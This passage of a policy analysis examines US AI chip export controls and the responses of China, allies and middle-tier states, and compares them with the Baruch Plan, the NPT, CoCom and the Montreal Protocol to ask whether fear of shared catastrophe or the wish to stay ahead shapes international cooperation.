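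The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes export controls, gave narrower reasons in the October 2022 rules. It said that advanced chips and supercomputers helped China modernise its military, develop weapons of mass destruction and abuse human rights (BIS, 2022). These are all deliberate acts by a government, and none requires an AI to escape human control. Covington's *US imposes additional export controls restrictions on advanced computing* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, connected the rules to Sullivan's speech and called the approach "technology containment".

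The American government came closest to citing a shared catastrophe in January 2025, when the departing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. The rule restricted chip exports to most of the world, as well as exports of the most advanced models' weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes the rule's purpose as keeping advanced AI away from malicious actors while giving access to those who accepted safety and security conditions. Stopping a terrorist group from using AI to design a pathogen would protect China as well as the United States, so this reason overlaps with a catastrophe belief. But the rule left American companies free to build systems of any size at home. It addressed the danger of the wrong people having AI, on the assumption that Americans could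 be trusted with it.

Under President Trump, the official reasons for the controls have again been about leadership. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority". In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule against Chinese companies using American chips through data centres in other countries, which it said would stop them from getting around the existing restrictions. The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work. Treasury Secretary Bessent had negotiated the AI incident channel with China two months earlier, so his department was discussing a shared danger with China while helping to restrict its access to chips. Washington did not publicly offer to relax the controls if China accepted a limit on training.

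### How China responded

In November 2022, an opinion piece by Lamb (2022) for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN cited Sullivan's remarks on technological leadership and criticized American strategy for its "Cold War mentality". Chinese officials used similar language four years later. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry accused Washington of unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries and of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law against people and companies abroad. The commerce ministry said that the United States had "generalized the concept of national security" and departed from what the two presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The timing probably didn't help, since Washington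 issued the November rule just as Trump left for China to meet Xi, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

China's complaint about suppression is partly correct by the Americans' own account, because a government that wants the largest possible lead also wants its rival's chip industry to stay behind. But Chinese officials said much the same about Amodei's essay, which gave loss of control as its main reason for restrictions. They would probably object to any restriction aimed at China, so their statements are weak evidence of how much the American motive matters to them. China's actions are better evidence, because China had to give something up to take them.

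China began to retaliate by restricting mineral exports. In July 2023 it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military electronics. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, a day after Washington tightened the chip controls. In late September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, and ten days later China announced much wider controls on rare earths. The two governments then agreed a trade truce. The United States suspended its ownership rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), and China suspended most of its October measures for about as long.

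The truce covered tariffs and farm goods too, so it is hard to say how much the minerals alone achieved. Still, the United States gave up a measure within weeks of China's retaliation. China could retaliate in the same way against a country that imposed controls because it feared catastrophe, though China would have less reason to if it shared that fear.

China also spent more on making its own chips. In May 2024 it set up a third state investment fund for the industry, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The first fund dates from 2014, well before the controls, so China would have wanted an independent chip industry anyway. The controls made that goal more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who could no longer buy the best foreign products.

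### What happened when the United States started selling again?

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American limits. Three months later it allowed them again, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the revenue.

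The January 2026 rule put the H200 decision into effect. BIS would now consider licence applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. An exporter had to show that sales to China would not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory had to test the chips in the United States. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number of the same chips shipped to American customers for use in the United States.

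This last condition suits a government that cares about relative position. China could buy up to 500,000 H200s if American customers had received 1 million, and up to 1 million if they had received 2 million, so the ratio stays the same while both countries' computing power grows. A government that feared what an uncontrolled AI might do to everyone would want to limit the total, which a ceiling that rises with American sales does not do. The rule also brought back something like the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected, because it let China buy H200s when Nvidia was already selling its newer Blackwell chips to other customers.

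The 25% charge is harder to explain as a security measure. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the arrangement routed the chips through the United States so the government could collect the charge as a tariff. The charge doesn't make a sale safer, because a chip can train the same model whether or not Washington receives a share of the price.

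The charge on H200 sales doesn't prove that the security argument was insincere. The administration may have judged that the chip was old enough to sell, and then decided to profit from it. It may also have thought that Chinese dependence on American chips was good for security. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head at the time, argued for years against conceding the Chinese market. But accepting payment for relaxing a restriction shows everyone that the restriction has a price. If Washington asks a third state to give up its own sales to China for the sake of security, that state can reasonably ask why American companies are allowed theirs.

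Two other details make the security argument less convincing. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Under the January rule, BIS also still refused by default when a Chinese company wanted the chips for a site outside China. On paper, the policy was stricter about a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia than about one in Shanghai, although the Chinese armed forces could gain access to the one in Shanghai far more easily.

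China was slow to buy the H200. Its internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials had urged companies to avoid that chip. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The next month China admitted a limited number for ByteDance and Tencent under its own import licences (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in its third quarter and then stopped (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). If the 25% charge applied to all of these sales, it raised about $600 million.

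A government that expected to lose a decisive race within a few years would presumably take every good chip it could get. China's reluctance might therefore mean that it does not hold a strong dominance belief, but there are other explanations. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's better hardware. Washington had also stopped and restarted sales within a few months, which made it an unreliable supplier. And Chinese companies may have had little need for the H200. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained, possibly in data centres abroad, on Blackwell chips that Washington had banned from export to China.

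Whichever explanation is right, China's response makes it harder to enforce a future agreement by withholding chips, because that threat works only on a state that wants to buy them. China has reacted to pressure by looking for other supplies, as neighbours pressed by Russia did in the 1990s, so it will be less vulnerable if another state ever needs to cut off its chips to prevent a catastrophe.

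### Why did the Netherlands and Japan go along?

Dutch and Japanese companies make chipmaking machines that China cannot easily replace, so American controls on them would have achieved much less on their own. After months of talks with Washington, the Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own export licence requirements in 2023. Japan's covered 23 types of equipment. The Dutch government had never allowed ASML to ship its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, and the 2023 rules covered the more advanced models of the previous generation, ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines.

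The Dutch and Japanese governments gave their own reasons for their chip controls. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament in a letter that the measures would keep Dutch technology out of undesirable military uses, avoid long-term strategic dependence and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The letter did not name China. Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said that his country's rules were not aimed at any particular state. Neither minister cited a danger of uncontrolled AI as a reason for the rules.

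The competitive motive behind the American controls evidently did not stop Japan and the Netherlands from cooperating, and in the Dutch case it may have helped. Unlike most countries, the Netherlands has a technological lead of its own to protect, so it could share part of the American aim. Both countries are also American allies that depend on Washington for their defence, and both belonged to the Western export-control system of the Cold War. The conflict-expectations model would therefore predict that they give way more readily than a rival. American toolmakers had already lost Chinese sales under the October 2022 rules, so the two countries were also accepting a burden that American companies shared.

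Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warns that Japan and the Netherlands might refuse or delay further controls if Washington tried to keep advanced chips for itself and restricted even its allies. In the worst case, they might withdraw existing controls, which would help Chinese chipmakers catch up quickly.

### The diffusion rule and the middle tier

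The January 2025 diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies faced almost no restrictions. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained cut off. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and Singapore, were in the middle tier.

According to the Carnegie Endowment's analysis, a company in a middle-tier country could import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100 chips a year without a licence. Each country could receive up to 50,000 between 2025 and 2027, or twice as many if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Large American cloud companies could exceed these limits if they met strict security standards, but could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. The rule did not mention any way for a country to move up to the top tier.

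India and Israel complained about their exclusion from the rule's top tier. The European Commission also complained, because the rule put ten EU members in the top tier and the other seventeen in the middle one. Two of its senior members said in a joint statement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. They wanted Washington to treat all EU members as allies. They didn't argue that restricting China was wrong or that the rule's real purpose was domination.

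In May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply with the diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes this decision partly to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. BIS did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026. By then the US government had licensed ByteDance and Tencent to buy H200s, up to 100,000 each as James understands it. Each allowance was twice the basic limit the rule would have set for all of India over three years.

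### The five countries named in November 2026

The new rule on remote access brought many of the same governments back into the dispute. It requires a licence for advanced chips that will go into any data centre providing companies based in China or another embargoed country with more than the computing power of about 760 H100s. BIS also began to require licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, all of which had been in the middle tier, citing the risk that companies would divert chips to China. It exempted most shipments to American companies there.

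Under the first part of the rule, whether a data centre needs a licence depends on its customers. A site in Malaysia could rent ten times the threshold to an American developer training a model without a licence, but would need one to rent the same amount to a Chinese developer training the same model. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would monitor any site with more than 16 such chips, whoever used them. A rule against dangerous training would have to work more like that agreement.

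Malaysia had a lot to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, nevertheless said at once that operators should comply, and asked Washington to explain the licence requirements and the limits on services to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). Two weeks later, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). He then told two ministers to meet chipmakers and assess the effects, because tens of thousands of jobs might be at risk, and raised the issue with Singapore's prime minister (The Straits Times,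 *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions*, 2026).

Singapore mainly defended its reputation. Its government said it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that officials were discussing the rule with Washington and that an investigation into the company Megaspeed was continuing (Stan 2026, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*).

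### Would another motive have changed the response?

The third states complained about money, rank and jurisdiction. They might have done so even if the United States had imposed the same rules out of fear of catastrophe. The table compares what Washington wanted from each group with what it got.

| Third states | What Washington wanted | How it treated them | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands and Japan, 2023 | Limits on their own sales of chipmaking machines to China | As partners, under limits similar to those on American firms | Adopted their own licence rules |
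| Middle-tier states, 2025 | Acceptance of limits on the chips they could import | As less trusted than 18 allies | Several protested, and Washington dropped the rule |
| Malaysia and Singapore, 2026 | Licences for imports and limits on service to Chinese customers | As diversion risks, with most American firms exempt | Cooperated in part and sought talks; Malaysia rejected limits on non-American investors |

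The American motive was competitive in all three cases, so motive can't explain why the responses differed, but the burden on each country and how the United States treated it can. The diffusion rule helps to separate these two explanations. The Carnegie Endowment judged that the rule's limit of 50,000 chips would cover much of the commercial use in most middle-tier countries, though not in India. A country that was unlikely to reach the limit soon faced little immediate burden, so a protest from it was more likely to be about its rank or its future prospects.

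This partly supports the view that states object to cost and unequal treatment whatever the sender's motive. But the motive also affects the rules the sender writes. A government that wants to stay ahead of China has good reason to rank countries by how close they are to China and to exempt its own companies, while one that feared an uncontrolled AI from any laboratory would have less reason to do either. The American motive may therefore have caused part of what the middle-tier states disliked, even if they never mentioned it.

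Public statements are also a poor guide to what these governments think. Unlike China, Malaysia and Singapore have reason to avoid accusing Washington of seeking domination, because they depend on American chips and investment and are asking Washington for licences.

A clean test would need a rule that imposed the same economic costs but had a different purpose and treated countries equally. Suppose an agreement capped the size of every data centre, including American ones, and ignored customers' nationality. India could no longer complain that it ranked below Germany or Japan. China would find it harder to call the rule an attempt to suppress its industry, though it could still do so if the cap froze the existing American lead. Malaysia's objection to American rules for non-American investors would also be much weaker if Malaysia had signed the agreement itself. But if the cap cancelled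 the same data centres, it would put the same Malaysian jobs at risk, and Anwar would still ask who would pay for the losses.

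## What happened when earlier controls mixed fear of disaster with the wish to stay ahead?

No government has tested two AI rules that impose the same burdens and differ only in purpose, so the available comparisons are rougher and come from earlier controls in other fields. Since 1945, governments have tried to control atomic energy, exports to communist countries, and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Their reasons ranged from wanting to stay ahead of a rival to fearing a harm that would affect everyone. Four of these attempts can be compared by what their sponsors said they feared, who would have gained an advantage, who had to follow the rules, who joined, and what happened to violators.

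### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, offered to give them up under a system of international control. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them.

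In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) presented the danger as shared, telling the commission that war would hurt "victor, vanquished, and neutrals alike". But he also spoke of weapons as an advantage, saying that a country would need more than words before it gave up "any winning weapons".

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds the same mixture among the plan's American supporters. Many scientists feared an arms race that would end with the destruction of cities. Some officials backed international control because it was popular, or because they expected the Soviet Union to take the blame if negotiations failed. Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, told Congress that there must be either an enforceable ban or "exclusive supremacy" for the United States and its dependable allies. He usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years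 to build a bomb, but it tested its first in August 1949. Anyone who believed his estimate had little reason to fear a breakdown in the talks, because the United States could expect to stay far ahead without an agreement.

The order of the steps also favoured the United States. The authority would first survey the world's uranium and thorium, including Soviet deposits, and control would then take effect in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the whole system was working, with penalties in place. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn Soviet secrets in the early stages and then quit, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made the same complaint at the time, writing that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and American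 ignorance of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much trust this required. Suppose a working system of control is worth 10 to each side, and a side that has exposed itself loses 15 if the other backs out. The side that moves first should agree only if it sees more than a 60% chance that the other will finish, while the side that moves last needs hardly any trust.

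Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order, so the United States would have had to act first. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, he wanted them to wait until the ban took effect before considering how to ensure compliance. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. According to *Atomic Energy Control*, a newspaper report from that August, Gromyko conceded that the Security Council might impose sanctions but said the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. In a telegram from Moscow, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, Smith (1946) called the proposal disingenuous and thought it was partly a bid for moral leadership.

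Much of the public argument was about the veto. An earlier American draft, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, had deliberately left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, and Baruch added them. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto mattered little, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not the Security Council approved.

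They were right about force, but the veto also affected legitimacy. Without the veto, an international body could have authorised an attack on Soviet atomic sites over Soviet objections. Most United Nations members were then closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union, and Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling organisation to be "in reality, probably… American". A vote by such a body would have reassured few people in Moscow about American motives.

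In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a way to keep the American monopoly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, adds that Molotov knew the Soviet position on inspection looked weak. In November he asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed. This brought the two sides' stated positions closer but kept the veto. At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

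The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even if the United States had not also wanted to stay ahead. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail. The two countries were already quarrelling over Europe and Iran, and any inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. However, the American terms did allow Molotov to make an accusation that was largely accurate.

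In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot suggested that the United States enforce the plan by threatening to destroy Soviet atomic facilities with atomic bombs unless Moscow accepted it. The United States could have defended such an attack as a way to prevent a catastrophic arms race, but the attack would also have preserved the American monopoly. Nobody outside Washington could have told which was the real purpose.

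### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain

In the mid-1960s the same two rivals, by then both heavily armed, worked together to draft the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. According to *The Nuclear Club*, a history of the treaty, the official club of nuclear powers closed to new entrants on New Year's Day 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their weapons, but every other state that joined the treaty had to renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections.

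About 190 states belong to the treaty, which is surprising given how unequal its duties are. One explanation is that most governments expected to be safer if nuclear weapons did not spread. Each new arsenal adds some risk of an accident, a theft or a war, and the fallout would cross borders. A country without the bomb also has a more local reason to join, since forgoing the bomb is safer if its neighbours do the same. On this account, the NPT is a bargain in which the non-nuclear states gave up weapons, and in return the five nuclear-weapon states promised to pursue disarmament and everyone kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

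The history partly supports this. Gibbons (2021) notes that other states, beginning with Ireland, had called for such an agreement since the 1950s, and that the superpowers took longer to decide that widespread proliferation endangered them. The demand for a limit therefore did not come only from the countries that would keep their weapons.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as collusion

The other explanation is that the NPT is a cartel, in which the states that already had the bomb agreed to keep everyone else out. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that neither explanation is sufficient alone. Some states would have wanted the bomb whatever others did, so the superpowers had to coerce them. But coercion takes substantial resources, and the superpowers could manage it only because most states complied voluntarily.

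Suppose stopping proliferation is worth 10 units of effort to each superpower, and restraining one determined state takes 1 unit (the numbers are invented). With 12 such states, the superpowers can share the work and contribute 6 units each. One acting alone would need 12 and would do better to give up. With 30 such states, each superpower would have to contribute 15 even if they shared the work, and the treaty would collapse. The bargain keeps the number of resisting states low, and collusion between the superpowers makes it worthwhile to restrain those that remain.

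The superpowers also had to cooperate because each needed the other to police its own side. If Washington had stopped its allies from building bombs while Moscow let its allies go ahead, Moscow would have gained.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers colluded because they worried about their position. France and China had become harder to manage once they had their own nuclear weapons, and the superpowers did not want more allies to follow them. Coe and Vaynman tested their theory with data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or broke it. The data supported the theory's predictions, and they concluded, contrary to earlier studies, that the treaty had substantially reduced proliferation.

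Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who reviewed the article for *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017), doubts this explanation of the superpowers' change of mind. He thinks the decisive change was the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States. Once both countries were vulnerable, they had to make a nuclear war less likely, and for Moscow that meant above all keeping the bomb away from West Germany. If Nuti is right, fear of a shared disaster mattered more, though the Soviet fear of Germany was also a fear of one particular rival. The superpowers could have held both motives and negotiated in much the same way as if they had held only one.

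In the same forum, Hal Brands points out that the collusion also benefited other countries. A state that gave up the bomb needed to believe that the great powers would stop its peers from getting one, because otherwise its restraint would have left it at a disadvantage. An enforcer protecting its own position can therefore still provide something other states value, which helps explain why so many accepted an unequal treaty.

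Enforcement was uneven, though. Julia Macdonald points out that the United States seems to have been gentler with countries it needed. When Israel, South Africa and Pakistan went ahead with nuclear weapons, American officials began urging them to keep quiet about it. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said of the American objection to Pakistan's programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being."

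### Disarmament and the exemption for India

The treaty's critics most often complain that the five nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain, which was to work towards disarmament. They have kept it in part, since the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to around 12,000. But none of the five has disarmed, and all are modernising their arsenals. In 1995 the members had to decide whether to extend the treaty. *A subtle call to greatness* describes how the American delegation outmanoeuvred a large majority of states to make it permanent without conditions. After that, the non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

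In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The NPT's review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document for the third time in a row, according to BASIC's *Broken Promises on Disarmament*. Yet hardly any member has left the NPT. Governments can resent an arrangement for decades and still prefer it to their neighbours being free to build bombs.

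The exemption for India caused a different kind of grievance. India never joined the NPT, and it tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. After the first test, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which later refused to supply non-nuclear states unless they opened all their nuclear sites to inspection. In September 2008, at the urging of the United States, the group exempted India from this rule. India agreed to inspections of its civilian reactors but not its weapons programme.

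Defenders of the exemption pointed out that it brought inspectors into Indian reactors they could not otherwise have visited, and that India had a good record of not passing on nuclear technology. But the United States also wanted India as a counterweight to China, and it did not support the same treatment for Pakistan. Countries such as Brazil and South Africa, which had given up nuclear weapons or the option to build them, saw India gain access to the same trade after refusing to do so. How an enforcer treats a useful friend is one of the few outward signs of its motive, and in this case the United States put its rivalry with China ahead of the rule.

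The treaty does not list penalties. Inspectors report violations to the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, which can refer them to the Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto. The Council imposed sanctions on Iran, which was a member, and on North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Collisions* lists inadequate enforcement among the reasons many people think the system is in distress. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* attributes this distress to growing rivalry between the great powers, whose cooperation used to sustain the system. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict roughly this effect.

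### CoCom and the embargo on the Soviet bloc

The United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet Union and its satellites. CoCom did not claim to protect the countries it targeted. It met in secret, and its decisions had to be unanimous. Bown (2023) explains that this requirement caused little trouble at first because Western Europe and Japan were recovering from the war and depended on American aid.

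The members shared an enemy but disagreed about how much trade to give up. According to Mastanduno's *Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988), American officials wanted to wage economic warfare by withholding general industrial goods as well as arms, to weaken the whole Soviet economy. The Europeans preferred a narrower embargo on items of direct military use. They needed the trade, and American officials themselves estimated that Western Europe would have to import $5 billion to $6 billion of goods from the East during its recovery. Norway, Denmark and Belgium also worried that economic warfare might provoke the Soviet Union.

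The Korean War, which began in 1950, brought the Europeans closer to the American position because it made a Soviet attack seem more likely. In 1951 Congress passed the Battle Act, which threatened to end aid to any country that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. The act let the president make exceptions, and the administration made them. The State Department had argued all along against coercing allies over the lists of restricted goods.

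After the fighting in Korea stopped in 1953, Winston Churchill's government pressed for shorter lists. The members agreed in August 1954 to shorten all three.

| CoCom list | Items before | Items after |
|---|---|---|
| List I | 270 | 167 |
| List II | 80 | 23 |
| List III (surveillance only) | 124 | 62 |
| Total | 474 | 252 |

The allies thus removed almost half of the items. The United States had been restricting another 113 on its own, and it then cut its national list to roughly match. In return, the other members agreed to enforce the remaining controls better, which Mastanduno calls a tacit exchange. American officials ended up with a narrower embargo than they wanted, but their partners were more willing to apply it.

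CoCom members also split over China. During the Korean War they restricted trade with China more severely than trade with the Soviet Union, as ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* recounts. Britain abandoned this "China differential" in 1957 and other members followed, while the United States kept a near-total embargo until the early 1970s.

CoCom had no treaty and no power to punish. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) describes it as an informal organisation through which governments tried to coordinate their national controls. Members could ask each other for exceptions. When a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba and a Norwegian firm sold the Soviet Union equipment that helped it make quieter submarine propellers, national governments imposed the penalties. Japan prosecuted employees, and Congress restricted both companies'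 access to the American market.

CoCom lasted until 1994, which shows that controls with a purely competitive purpose can last a long time. The allied governments needed only to fear the Soviet Union, and their cooperation rose and fell with that fear. They did not need to believe that Soviet technology endangered the Soviet Union too. But CoCom's membership never extended far beyond American allies, and neutral countries were harder to enlist. Under American pressure, Switzerland quietly agreed in 1951 to limit strategic exports, but it did not join CoCom or publicly endorse the embargo.

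The current chip controls resemble CoCom in purpose, though no committee of allies decides what goes on the list.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade measures

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so its loss would have caused more skin cancer, eye disease and crop damage in every country, no matter which had released the chemicals. This case comes closest to having a catastrophe belief as its only motive, although the catastrophe was slow.

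The Montreal Protocol's negotiators worried that CFC factories would move to countries outside the agreement, so they required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members starting in 1990. A revision that year also banned exports to non-members starting in 1993. The restrictions later extended to products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A state that stayed out would keep the right to use CFCs but would lose most of its suppliers and customers. The threat was credible because the protocol could not take effect until countries responsible for at least two-thirds of world consumption had joined.

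A non-member could escape the restrictions by showing that it was complying with the limits anyway, for example because it had stopped using CFCs. The penalty therefore depended on conduct. By contrast, a Soviet factory in 1955 could not have got itself removed from CoCom's lists by changing what it made.

Developing countries had contributed little to ozone depletion and objected to paying for it. The Montreal Protocol gave those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year a ten-year grace period. China and India still stayed out, because they wanted refrigerators for their growing populations and expected substitutes to cost more. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay the extra costs of switching, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

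The fund addressed free-riding, which shared fear does not prevent. Richer members could afford to pay others to take part because they expected to gain so much from Chinese and Indian participation. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers on the executive committee that controls the money, and a decision requires a majority of each group.

Members of the Montreal Protocol have generally treated violations as problems to be fixed. Russia announced in 1995 that it could not meet the deadline for ending CFC use. The other members restricted its CFC exports while donors paid for it to close its CFC factories, and Russia closed them by the end of 2000. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and the emissions fell again without any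 trade sanctions.

Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, but there was suspicion about motives at the start. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that many Europeans thought American companies had substitutes ready and wanted to use the treaty to take over their markets. It is encouraging that the suspicion faded, but European producers could develop substitutes too, so it was fairly easy for them to stop worrying about the Americans.

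### How much did cheap substitutes matter?

The Montreal Protocol probably succeeded more because the cuts cost little relative to their benefits than because countries shared a fear, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that shared fear produces a broad and legitimate coalition. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the agreed cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it long-run benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mainly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, some 65 times the cost. Such estimates depend heavily on how one values a life, but the United States would have gained by acting alone even if the agency had been wrong by a factor of fifty.

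So the leading country would have wanted to cut CFCs whatever others did, which means it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. It only had to persuade the others to follow. A government that expects large profits or military power from the next AI system is unlikely to be in the same position.

The prospect of a ban, however, created the market for substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, had researched alternatives earlier but saw no market for them while CFCs were cheap and legal. It backed international limits in 1986 and announced two years later that it would stop making CFCs. Governments' motives may therefore have mattered early on, by making them willing to threaten a ban before they knew exactly what it would cost.

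Climate change, like ozone loss, is a shared danger that scientists have warned governments about for decades, but wide acknowledgement of it was not enough to secure cooperation when the cost of avoiding it was high. Replacing fossil fuels looked far more expensive than replacing CFCs, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had no trade measures against countries that stayed out. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew.

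### What can four cases show about motive?

| | Stated fear | Who would be ahead | Who bore the duties | Who joined | Treatment of violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Atomic war that would ruin everyone | The United States, until the last stage | All states, with American disarmament last | Never took effect | Proposed punishment that no veto could block |
| NPT | The spread of nuclear weapons | Five nuclear powers | Mainly states without the bomb | About 190 states | Security Council sanctions on some; an exemption for India, a non-member |
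| CoCom | Soviet military strength | The United States and its allies | The members' own exporters | American allies | Diplomatic pressure and national penalties |
| Montreal Protocol | Harm to everyone from ozone loss | No state, though makers of substitutes gained | Rich states first, poorer states later | All UN members | Help with compliance; trade limits on outsiders |

The two controls that attracted nearly every state were those whose stated purpose most states shared. CoCom's purpose was competitive, and it never spread far beyond one side of the Cold War. This is consistent with the idea that a catastrophe belief makes a broader coalition possible. It doesn't show that such a belief is enough, because Baruch appealed to a shared catastrophe and failed. An enforcer also doesn't have to be disinterested, since the superpowers gained a great deal from the NPT and most countries joined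 it anyway.

The pattern is also weak evidence because the cases differ in many other ways. The Montreal Protocol had the least mixed motive, but it also had the lowest compliance costs, compensation for poorer members, and a product of little military value. Any of these could explain why it did better than the Baruch Plan. Coding just four such differences as present or absent would give 16 possible combinations, and with only four cases, no statistical method can separate the effects.

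Adding cases would help only somewhat, because a sponsor's motive affects how it designs a control. A sponsor that fears a shared harm has reason to pay others to join, as rich countries did through the ozone fund, while one that wants to stay ahead has reason to disarm last. Comparing only controls with the same design would therefore miss the effect that motive has through design, but including different designs would overstate the effect of motive by counting results that any sponsor might have achieved by offering the same terms. Official reasons are also an imperfect measure of real ones, as the mixed support for the Baruch Plan shows.

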